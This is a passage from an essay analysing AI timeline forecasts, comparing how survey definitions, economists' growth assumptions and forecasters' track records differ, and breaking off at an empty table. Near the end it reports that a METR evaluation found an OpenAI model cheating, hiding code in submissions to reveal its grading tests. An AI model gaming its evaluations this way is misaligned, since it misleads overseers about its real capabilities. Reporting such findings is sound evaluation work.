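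One person could hold all three views. The superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060 and a 95% chance by 2120, which gives about 58% by 2070 on a straight line between those points. If AGI can only come after advanced AI, a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 implies only about a 22% chance that cheap machines can do all human work by then, given that advanced AI exists. If a year of 15% growth would require AGI, the forecasts also imply about a 29% chance that AGI would have produced such a year by 2070, given that AGI exists by then. Someone who expects robots to lag well behind software, and shortages or regulation to slow growth, could believe this. The growth threshold is also very high. Even the Industrial Revolution did not reach it, and world output was still growing by only about 2% a year at the end of the nineteenth century.

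But on the same straight-line method, half of the chance of advanced AI by 2070 falls before about 2048. Our imaginary forecaster therefore has to think that robots and costs would probably still be a problem some twenty years after a machine had passed the four tests. Her answers on Nick Bostrom are harder to reconcile with this position. Interpolating between the tournament's figures for 2050 and 2100 gives a 42% chance that he will have affirmed that AGI exists by 2070, three times the survey's 13%. She could say that Bostrom would accept an AGI that can't fix a sink, but that explanation relies heavily on one philosopher's choice of words.

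Two of the superforecasters' answers in the follow-up survey contradict each other. They gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070, but gave a year of 15% growth, which is the same event, only a 3% chance by 2100. Taking medians can't explain this, because if every respondent had given the later date at least as high a chance as the earlier one, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high too. The gap is small, but the domain experts made the same mistake by a wider margin. Only one of the two questions used the label "transformative AI". My guess is that the label made people think about AI, while the plain growth question made them think about the history of growth. I would put little weight on this guess if the pattern weren't the same in both groups.

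Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to the format of the question. In an earlier survey by FRI, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. XPT participants also answered differently when the wording was vaguer. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", a deadline only two years later. Among the experts, the shares were 36% and 61%.

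Researchers have put the superforecasters' forecasts of computing costs and spending into Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports the results of putting similar inputs into Epoch's Direct Approach, another model of AI progress.

| Event by 2070 | Superforecasters' chance | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI" exists | about 58% | Tournament, interpolated |
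| Transformative AI, Epoch's model | 53% | Model using their inputs |
| Bostrom has affirmed AGI | about 42% | Tournament, interpolated |
| Transformative AI, Cotra's model | about 35% | Model using their inputs |
| AGI as cheap, full substitute for labour | 13% | Follow-up survey |
| Transformative AI as a year of 15% growth | 3.8% | Follow-up survey |

Much of each model result comes from the modellers' own assumptions, and no superforecaster made either forecast. Neither model requires a year of 15% growth. Still, the range from 3.8% to 58% shows that "the superforecasters' timeline" means little unless the question is specified.

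### Who answered which question

| Milestone | Who forecast it | Includes physical work? | Cost limit | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users | No | None | Four tests |
| General AI | Metaculus users | Yes | None | Four tests |
| "Advanced AI" | XPT participants | No | None | Four tests |
| AGI, 2022–23 | XPT participants | Yes, unless AI transforms the world in another way | "Cheap" | Nothing specified |
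| Transformative AI, 2022–23 | XPT participants | Not specified | None | World output |
| All tasks | AI researchers | Yes | Cheaper than workers | Nothing specified |
| All occupations | AI researchers | Yes | Cheaper than workers | Nothing specified |
| AGI, 2026 | LEAP experts and superforecasters | No | Five times human cost | Majority of the panel |

The easiest milestone on the list is Metaculus's weakly general AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets four tests that a typical college graduate could easily pass: a fairly lenient Turing test, puzzles about what pronouns refer to, the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could pass all four and still be unable to do any job. Metaculus once listed the same question as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence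 system be devised*, so people have quoted forecasts of these four tests as forecasts of AGI.

The detailed conditions of a forecasting question can also change the forecast date. Between October 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus's forecast moved from October 2027 to August 2028, even though models had improved. One condition is that the system has seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. Laboratories train on much of the internet and have no obvious reason to remove the exams or prove that they have. The forecast therefore depends partly on whether anyone will try to meet the conditions.

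Metaculus's harder question, whose criteria Longterm Wiki reproduces, also requires general robotic abilities and a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the AI as a machine. The XPT used that Turing test in its definition of "advanced AI" but left out the robotic abilities.

LEAP's 2026 definition is much harder to meet than Metaculus's weak one, because the system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation can delay it. But the definition allows the system to cost five times as much as a human worker. Few employers would replace a worker at that cost, so AGI in LEAP's sense could exist for years with little effect on jobs, and it would not count as "cheap" under the XPT's follow-up definition. In a footnote to its results, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the milestone as AI that beats "top human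 performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best lawyer in the world is much harder than beating one at the 90th percentile, so anyone who takes the definition from the footnote will attach the panel's date of 2050 to a harder milestone.

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a survey of AI researchers run by the research group AI Impacts and published by Grace and colleagues in 2024. Respondents asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a median of 2047, while those asked when machines could do the same for every occupation gave a median of 2116.

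An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the surveyed researchers forecast that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 years later than every task. Grace and colleagues could not say why, but the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Respondents to the occupations question first made forecasts for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably makes people forecast later dates. Someone who gives each of 20 occupations a 95% chance of being automatable by some year, and treats them as independent, should give only a 36% chance that all 20 will be. People who think of "every task" as one vague achievement may never make that calculation.

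Differing milestones affected the XPT too. One team cited AI Impacts' 2022 median of 2059 as a reason to expect AI sooner, according to the rationales that Hadshar quotes. That median was for all tasks, while the same survey's median for all occupations was 2164.

Companies can also write their own definition and announce that AI has met it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) declared that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met the definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. It called this the first of four stages and claimed that it came "a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible", although Dario Amodei had forecast something more impressive for 2026 or 2027. Four months before the announcement, LEAP's median expert had forecast AGI for 2050. LEAP defines AGI differently, so Astra could meet Forrester's definition without meeting LEAP's.

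### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In November 2025 FRI published results from a LEAP question about three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, similar to those it used with economists. Critics soon objected to the choice of scenarios and to how FRI had reported the answers.

One critic argued that even the slow scenario described something near AGI. In that scenario, AI can resolve most customer complaints, book a week's family holiday as well as a good travel agent, and write a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. Metaculus forecasters, who tend to expect fast progress, didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. The critic also thought the lack of a stagnation option would push respondents' answers towards faster progress.

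A LEAP researcher replied that panelists only had to choose the scenario that best matched reality, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it. Some people had even complained that AI had already reached it. The critic's comparison with AGI does seem exaggerated, since in the slow scenario people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs and have to rewrite AI's novels heavily.

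The missing option is a more serious problem for comparisons between groups. An economist who expects AI to stall and an engineer who expects it to fall just short of the moderate scenario would both choose "slow". The close match between economists and AI experts in the FRI economists' survey could therefore hide a difference at the pessimistic end.

The other objection was that FRI had reported a predicted share of votes as a probability. FRI had said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question was what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the vote share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17%.

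The size of the error depends on how reliable people expect the panel to be. If, as before, 80% of the panel would recognise rapid progress and 10% would see it when it wasn't there, a predicted share of 23% implies a 19% chance of rapid progress, which is a small correction. With 60% and 20%, the implied chance falls to 7.5%. Nobody knows which calculation respondents made, if any. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question.

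FRI's researchers defended the format because it can be scored in 2030, even though people may still disagree then about how fast progress was. They also thought the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings. But they accepted the objection and corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

### Where the wording was the same

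In the XPT, superforecasters and domain experts often answered the same questions, so differences in wording can't explain the gaps between their forecasts there. On the Bostrom question, superforecasters gave 1% for 2030 and domain experts gave 9%, a tenfold difference in odds. The odds differed by a factor of about three for 2050 and a little over two for 2100. People may have had different ideas of what would convince Bostrom, and only five domain experts answered, but the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to score this question in 2030. The "advanced AI" question left less room for interpretation because it specified its tests, and the two groups' forecasts were still 14 years apart.

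Different question wording can't explain most of the gap between superforecasters and Metaculus either. Hadshar judges the XPT's "advanced AI" to be harder than Metaculus's weak milestone, then forecast for 2028, and easier than its strong one, then forecast for 2040. If the superforecasters had shared the Metaculus users' view of AI progress, their date should have fallen between those two, but it was 2060. So the difference in wording accounts for at most about 12 of the 32 years between 2028 and 2060. The comparison is slightly loose because the XPT kept the weak milestone's video game requirement, which the strong one lacks.

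Experts also disagree a great deal with each other when they answer identical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals and half to each individual's uncertainty. Some of that disagreement may come from interpreting the same words differently, but many LEAP questions are about measurable things such as electricity use, which leave little room for misreading.

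The laboratory leaders have not answered LEAP's questions, so the gap between their forecasts and the panel's is harder to judge. Amodei's phrase "better than almost all humans at almost all things" sets a lower bar than it seems to, since a system can know more law than almost all humans and still be worse than most lawyers. But in March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match the intellectual abilities of Nobel laureates in most disciplines by 2027. That standard is roughly as demanding as LEAP's definition, and the panel's median date is 23 years later.

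## Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

The explanations so far concern two different beliefs. Growth theory and slow diffusion could lead people to expect modest effects from a given AI system, while base rates of hype and a lack of hands-on use could lead them to expect the system itself to arrive late. How much each explanation matters depends on which belief the groups disagree about. Two attempts to find out, one from autumn 2025 and one from spring 2026, reached opposite conclusions.

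### Cunningham's compilation

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to growth, with the assumptions behind most of them. Cunningham compared forecasts by "AI insiders" and by "economists and institutionalists" and concluded, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought the two groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI's abilities would improve, and much less about how quickly firms would adopt it or how easily it could replace human work.

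Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by 0.7% over a decade. He assumes that AI can help with 20% of US tasks, that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that doing so saves 27% of the labour cost. Labour accounts for about 57% of the cost of such tasks, so the gain is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or 0.7%. The 20% comes from a 2023 study of language models, and the calculation doesn't allow for the models improving. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume in their baseline AGI scenario that machines can do all work within 20 years, and growth in their model reaches about 18% a year. Korinek is as much an academic economist as Acemoglu, so their profession can't explain the difference.

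Cunningham (2025) makes the same complaint more generally in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, his notes from a conference he had just attended. He writes that most academic forecasts assume no growth in capabilities.

But an economist who calculates the effects of today's AI tools may still expect better ones. The compilation shows that published forecasts are based on different assumptions about AI, not that the forecasters themselves expect different AI. For example, Epoch AI's growth model produces the highest forecast on the list, growth of 30% a year, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he doesn't personally expect that in the United States over the next ten years.

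The assumptions are also hard to sort into technical and economic ones. If AI could help with 60% of tasks instead of 20%, Acemoglu's formula would give 2.1% over the decade, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. That is three times his answer but still far below 18%. Reaching 18% would require changing the other numbers too, and one of them, the 23%, depends partly on how good and cheap AI is and partly on what firms are willing to do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) also traces the spread in forecasts, which range from 0.1% to 30%, to a few specific assumptions.

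Cunningham's conference notes contain some evidence against his own thesis. Metaculus forecasters expected rapid progress in AI capabilities, but they also expected economic measures such as the share of Americans in the labour force to stay fairly flat. They seem to have expected advanced AI but doubted its economic effects. Cunningham suggests that the flat forecasts could be consistent with dramatic expectations, because the forecasters are uncertain about AI progress and disagree with one another. This is possible, since a median barely moves if only a minority expects a collapse.

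Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have argued that real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, and those rates haven't risen. But investors could doubt either the AI or its economic effects, so interest rates can't settle whether the disagreement is about AI or about the economy.

### Growth under each scenario

Karger and colleagues could separate the two beliefs more clearly because the FRI economists' survey asked the same people for several forecasts. Respondents forecast US growth as they expected it, and then assuming that AI progress by 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

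| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

By the economists' figures, rapid AI progress would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. That is a large gain, but growth of 3.5% a year under rapid progress is still below the 4.1% average of 1951 to 1973, although the population was growing faster then. The median economist's 90th-percentile forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was 7%, so even most of their optimistic forecasts fall short of Dario Amodei's 10–15%.

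The AI experts' median forecast was 5.3%, but their forecasts varied widely. At least a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 10% or more for the late 2040s if progress was rapid, while three quarters of the economists gave 4.5% or less. Both groups had read the same description of the AI.

### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the uncertainty about growth came from uncertainty about AI. They used variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because the law of total variance splits it into two parts. If Y is growth and S is the scenario, then

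Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

The first term is the average spread of growth within each scenario. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that economists A and B both expect growth of 6% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't, with a standard deviation of one point in each case. A gives rapid progress a 50% chance and B gives it 10%. Their average probability is 30%, so mean growth is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2%. The variance between scenarios is 0.3 × (6 − 3.2)² + 0.7 × (2 − 3.2)² = 3.36. The variance within each scenario is 1, so the total variance is 4.36.

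The variance between scenarios has two sources. A's overall forecast is 4% and B's is 2.4%, each 0.8 points from the mean, so their disagreement about AI contributes 0.8² = 0.64. The remaining 2.72 comes from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

Now suppose that A and B both give rapid progress a 30% chance, but A thinks it would bring 8% growth and B thinks 4%. They disagree only about its economic effects. Their growth forecasts for rapid progress are each two percentage points from the average of 6%, which contributes 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the variance within scenarios.

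| Source of variance (invented example) | A and B differ only about AI | A and B differ only about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0 | 1.20 |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Disagreement about which scenario | 0.64 | 0 |
| Total | 4.36 | 5.56 |

In the middle column, the economists disagree only about AI, yet that disagreement makes up just 15% of the total. Finding out what people disagree about therefore requires comparing the two disagreement rows with each other and ignoring the uncertainty rows.

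The survey's calculation works the same way with more people. Karger and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile growth forecasts, once for the overall forecast and once for the rapid scenario. They hadn't asked for those percentiles in the slow and moderate scenarios, so they combined the two and inferred a single forecast for them from each person's other answers.

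| Share of variance | Economists, growth 2025–29 | Economists, growth 2045–49 | AI experts, growth 2045–49 | Economists, labour force participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

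In every column, people disagree far more about what AI will do to the economy than about how fast AI will progress. AI progress accounts for about 2% of the disagreement in the economists' near-term growth forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the researchers' online summary, which attributed 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. That figure adds the last two rows, and most of it is people's own uncertainty. The correct figure is 0.3%, which makes the paper's case look stronger.

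The result doesn't depend on the economists having similar views about AI. The figures imply that they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. Even if half of them had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain that it wouldn't happen, their disagreement about AI would have accounted for only about 8% of the variance. When Karger and colleagues split the economists at the median probability they gave to rapid progress, the upper half forecast slightly higher growth, but the two halves' forecasts overlapped heavily.

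### Problems with the split

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios biases the result towards Cunningham's critics. The economists disagreed most about the slow scenario (the middle half of them gave it probabilities from 17% to 60%), but the calculation doesn't count that as disagreement about AI. The bias is small because their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. Counting this disagreement would raise the share attributed to AI progress from 0.3% to roughly 2%, and leave about 15% for its effects.

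The dates are a more serious problem. The first growth question covers 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. An economist could believe that rapid progress would transform the economy and still forecast ordinary growth for a period that ends before the most capable systems exist. The later question has the opposite problem, because the scenarios don't specify how AI develops in the twenty years after 2030. If one expert thinks AI will stall after 2030 and another thinks it will keep improving, the calculation counts this as disagreement about economic effects. This may partly explain why, among AI experts, disagreement within scenarios rises from 14% of the variance in the first period to 31% in the second.

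Respondents may also have pictured weaker systems than the text described. The rapid scenario combines advances in research, writing, software and customer service with robots that can work in any home or factory. According to Karger and colleagues, the people who departed from it in their written reasons mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. They find this somewhat reassuring, since a shared departure adds little to the disagreement. But it would also lower everyone's growth forecasts, because in the bottleneck model, physical work that machines can't do limits growth. The median growth forecast of 3.5% may therefore partly reflect an expectation of slow progress in robotics.

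Some answers contradicted each other. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 7% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. Her 90th percentile for overall growth should then be around 7%. If she gives 4% instead, no forecast for the other scenarios can make her answers consistent. Karger and colleagues report that between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers were incoherent in this sense, depending on the question, and they excluded these answers from the analysis. Their detailed breakdown gives a lower range, about 6% to 16%. The excluded answers probably came from the economists whose forecasts depended most on the scenario. Some of these economists may not have been confused, because a normal curve is a poor fit for someone who expects either 2% or 7% growth and little in between.

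Two features of the survey probably made the growth forecasts more cautious. The researchers displayed historical data prominently, and they acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to it. They also capped the growth distributions at 10% so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. The cap is statistically sensible, but it lowers the answers that most resemble the forecasts of Cunningham's insiders.

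LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, which helps check whether the result was peculiar to one sample. The median economist there gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but still expected 2.5% growth for 2025 to 2029. That forecast isn't very informative, because ten more points of probability on a scenario that adds one point of growth should raise it by only 0.1 points. The 51 computer scientists gave rapid progress a slightly lower chance than the economists did, 15%, but expected it to bring 5% growth over the same period, compared with the economists' 3%. If the two professions had disagreed mainly about AI, they should have differed in the probabilities rather than in the growth they expected from rapid progress.

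### Which explanations this supports

Most of the gap between economists and ordinary AI staff is therefore about AI's effects, and growth theory and diffusion are the most important explanations for it. Bayesian Investor, who expects faster change than the survey's median respondent, also thinks that he and that respondent disagree about 2030 mostly over how quickly AI will spread through the economy. He expects the macroeconomic effects to become obvious in early 2030.

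Cunningham could still be right about the prominent insiders. The survey hardly reached them. About 2,200 invitations to industry staff produced 30 completed responses, and Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may miss the people with the most extreme beliefs about AI progress. Amodei may be imagining better AI than the rapid scenario describes. If so, economists' knowledge of how often new technologies are overhyped, and their unfamiliarity with the latest systems, could explain why they don't imagine it too.

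But persuading economists that rapid progress is coming would not bring them close to his forecast of 10%. A typical economist who became certain of the rapid scenario would raise her forecast for the late 2040s from 2.5% to 3.5%, about an eighth of the way. A typical AI expert with the same certainty would go from 3.0% to 5.3%, about a third of the way. The rest of the gap must come from different beliefs about AI's economic effects or from expecting AI to advance well beyond the scenario.

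Disagreements about AI and about the economy are hard to tell apart when AI can do nearly everything, because the ceiling in the bottleneck model then depends heavily on the last few tasks left to people. An economist and an engineer could both expect AI to surpass humans at most tasks and differ only about which jobs would remain for people, a disagreement about robots as much as about the economy.

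## Whose capability forecasts held up

Economists' and engineers' growth forecasts for the late 2040s can't be checked for decades, but some forecasts of AI capabilities already can. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons.

### The tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' 2022 forecasts with the outcomes of four questions about AI and two about climate technology. Three of the AI questions were about the benchmarks MATH (problems from mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold standard in July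 2025.

| Resolved question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance given to the MATH score that AI reached | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| Chance given to the MMLU score that AI reached | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| Chance given to the QuALITY score that AI reached | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| Chance given to olympiad gold when AI achieved it | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
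| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 Mt | 0.60 Mt | 0.01 Mt |

On average, the superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes a probability of 9.7% and the experts gave them 24.6%. The questions weren't independent, because largely the same advances in language models raised all the scores. If they had been, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', which is about 65 times higher. If the four results instead amount to one surprise, it was only two to four times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. That is decent evidence for the experts, though most of the results surprised them too.

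On both climate questions, by contrast, the superforecasters were closer than the experts, though both groups expected too much progress. Both thought hydrogen would be much cheaper than it turned out to be. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and the experts expected 60 times as much.

In every row of the table, the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did. This is roughly what we would expect from people who distrust enthusiasts in every field, and many XPT teams showed that distrust by citing the history of failed AI predictions. Their caution made their forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for language models. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. So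 a general discount on hype didn't give the superforecasters an overall advantage, because it didn't distinguish the technologies that would disappoint from those that wouldn't. One relevant difference between the technologies was probably that a laboratory can improve a language model by buying more chips, while a carbon-capture plant takes years to finance and build.

Extending the current trend is a simple way to treat the two technologies differently, and a program that did this beat the individual participants in both groups. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it did no better than the program. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A program that assumed no change also beat the individuals, and it would have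 been useless for forecasting scores on the MATH benchmark. The programs' good results are therefore weak evidence that extrapolation works for AI.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

Extrapolation would have failed badly in the first year of an earlier contest. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He recruited the forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions.

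The best score on MATH was then about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the 52% forecast surprisingly high. But on the day the first forecasts resolved, Google reported that its Minerva model had scored 50.3%, so nearly four years of expected progress took less than one. Linear extrapolation from the earlier scores would also have missed this result.

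MMLU scores also rose faster than expected, reaching 67.5%, above the forecast of 57.1%. Progress on video recognition was slightly faster than forecast. On the fourth benchmark, which measures whether a system can still recognise images altered to fool it, AI reached 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%. The forecasters had little incentive to work hard, since the average prize was about $20 per question. If Minerva had appeared one day later, their first-year forecast for MATH would have looked far better.

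Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 and graded them a year later, along with those from Metaculus and Hypermind. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, which is a strong result. Metaculus did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score fell far outside their range for the second year running.

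The XPT had asked about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt couldn't score its participants directly. Instead, he used Metaculus's August 2023 forecast to estimate the probability that the 2024 score would beat each group's 95th percentile, the level the group thought AI had only a 5% chance of exceeding. For the superforecasters, that probability was about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU. For the AI experts, it was about 15% and 30%. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and the Hypermind forecasters. Steinhardt was ranking his own forecasts among the others, and on only two benchmarks, but the XPT's own results later showed that the experts had been more accurate than the superforecasters on both.

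Steinhardt also noted that in the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only about five points above what Minerva had just scored. Many of them had presumably not heard of Minerva. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, so part of the initial gap came from some forecasters not having read the latest results. One specialist who took part in both contests wrote in a comment that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

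Experts don't always beat generalists on AI, however. A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought that machine-learning researchers were underestimating progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters, but he based this on hallway conversations. He thinks the researchers improved partly because they had to write down numbers and could win a little money.

### Caplan's exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet money on his scepticism about AI. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT one of his labour economics midterms. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, reports that it scored 31 out of 100, a D, which Caplan called "even worse than I expected".

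Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, accepted the bet set out in Caplan's *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI system of Barnett's choice. The system can take each exam once, and Caplan will grade it as he would a student. If it gets an A or A− on at least five of the six, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise, Barnett loses the $500 he paid in advance. Another economist, Alex Tabarrok, can throw out an exam if he finds it flawed or thinks the grading was unfair.

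Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73, the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He first suspected that the model had trained on his blog post about the exam, so he tried it on a midterm for a new course. Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the highest mark of anyone.

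Caplan did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. In early 2025 a prediction market put his chances at 7%. The bet is not yet settled, but Caplan's forecast of how quickly AI would improve at his exams was wrong by at least six years.

Caplan's base rate may still have been roughly right. If 5% of hyped technologies live up to their promises, the odds that AI would were 1 to 19. An exam result 19 times as likely if the enthusiasts were right as if they were wrong would bring those odds to even. Caplan had been prepared to change his mind, and did within three months. A reader of his first post made a different criticism, that someone who always applies this base rate will be right 95% of the time but miss every transformative technology. That seems true of people who stop at the base rate, but Caplan also took the exam result into account.

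Barnett had made the opposite mistake in another bet, underestimating AI trends even though he studied them for a living. He and Tamay Besiroglu bet on longer timelines, and the market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes his later explanation that his timelines "were simply too long". He had also failed to notice that past trends implied they would lose unless progress slowed a great deal.

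### Newer forecasts from the LEAP panel

The LEAP panel's first few waves suggest that forecasters hadn't adjusted enough after several years of such surprises. In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

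The panel's miss was less serious than it sounds. Progress it expected to take five years came in a few weeks, but the set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. The four leading models had solved one each, covering three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty, and the question counted the best score by any model, so one lucky result could decide it. The forecast was probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much. The forecasters also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

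By spring 2026 the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts on one question. They expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public's median was 2037. Panelists also forecast the longest task length that METR would measure at 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, all roughly double the record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

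On 8 May, while panelists were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That beat the public's forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the other two. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) says that METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. As a rough projection, that pace would take the record past 3.5 hours in June, to about 6.7 hours by the end of December and past eight hours in February 2027. The superforecasters were closer than the experts, but their forecast was probably still too late.

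This extrapolation assumes that Mythos Preview was on trend and not unusually good, and METR has since found such measurements harder to make. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the time horizon depended heavily on how it scored cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would grade it with. In September, METR instead based its testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks (METR's summary of that evaluation, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

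So the May figure is the clearest one to compare with the panel's forecasts, and by that figure alone the medians are slightly ahead of measured progress. If METR runs out of sufficiently hard tasks first, the eight-hour question may never have a clear answer. METR's eight-hour tasks are also easier than a day's work in a laboratory. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks this autumn, up from 13% in March, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

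### The record of people who expected more

The best test of forecasters with short timelines is a survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran for 2025. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Most had worked on AI for five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

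| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
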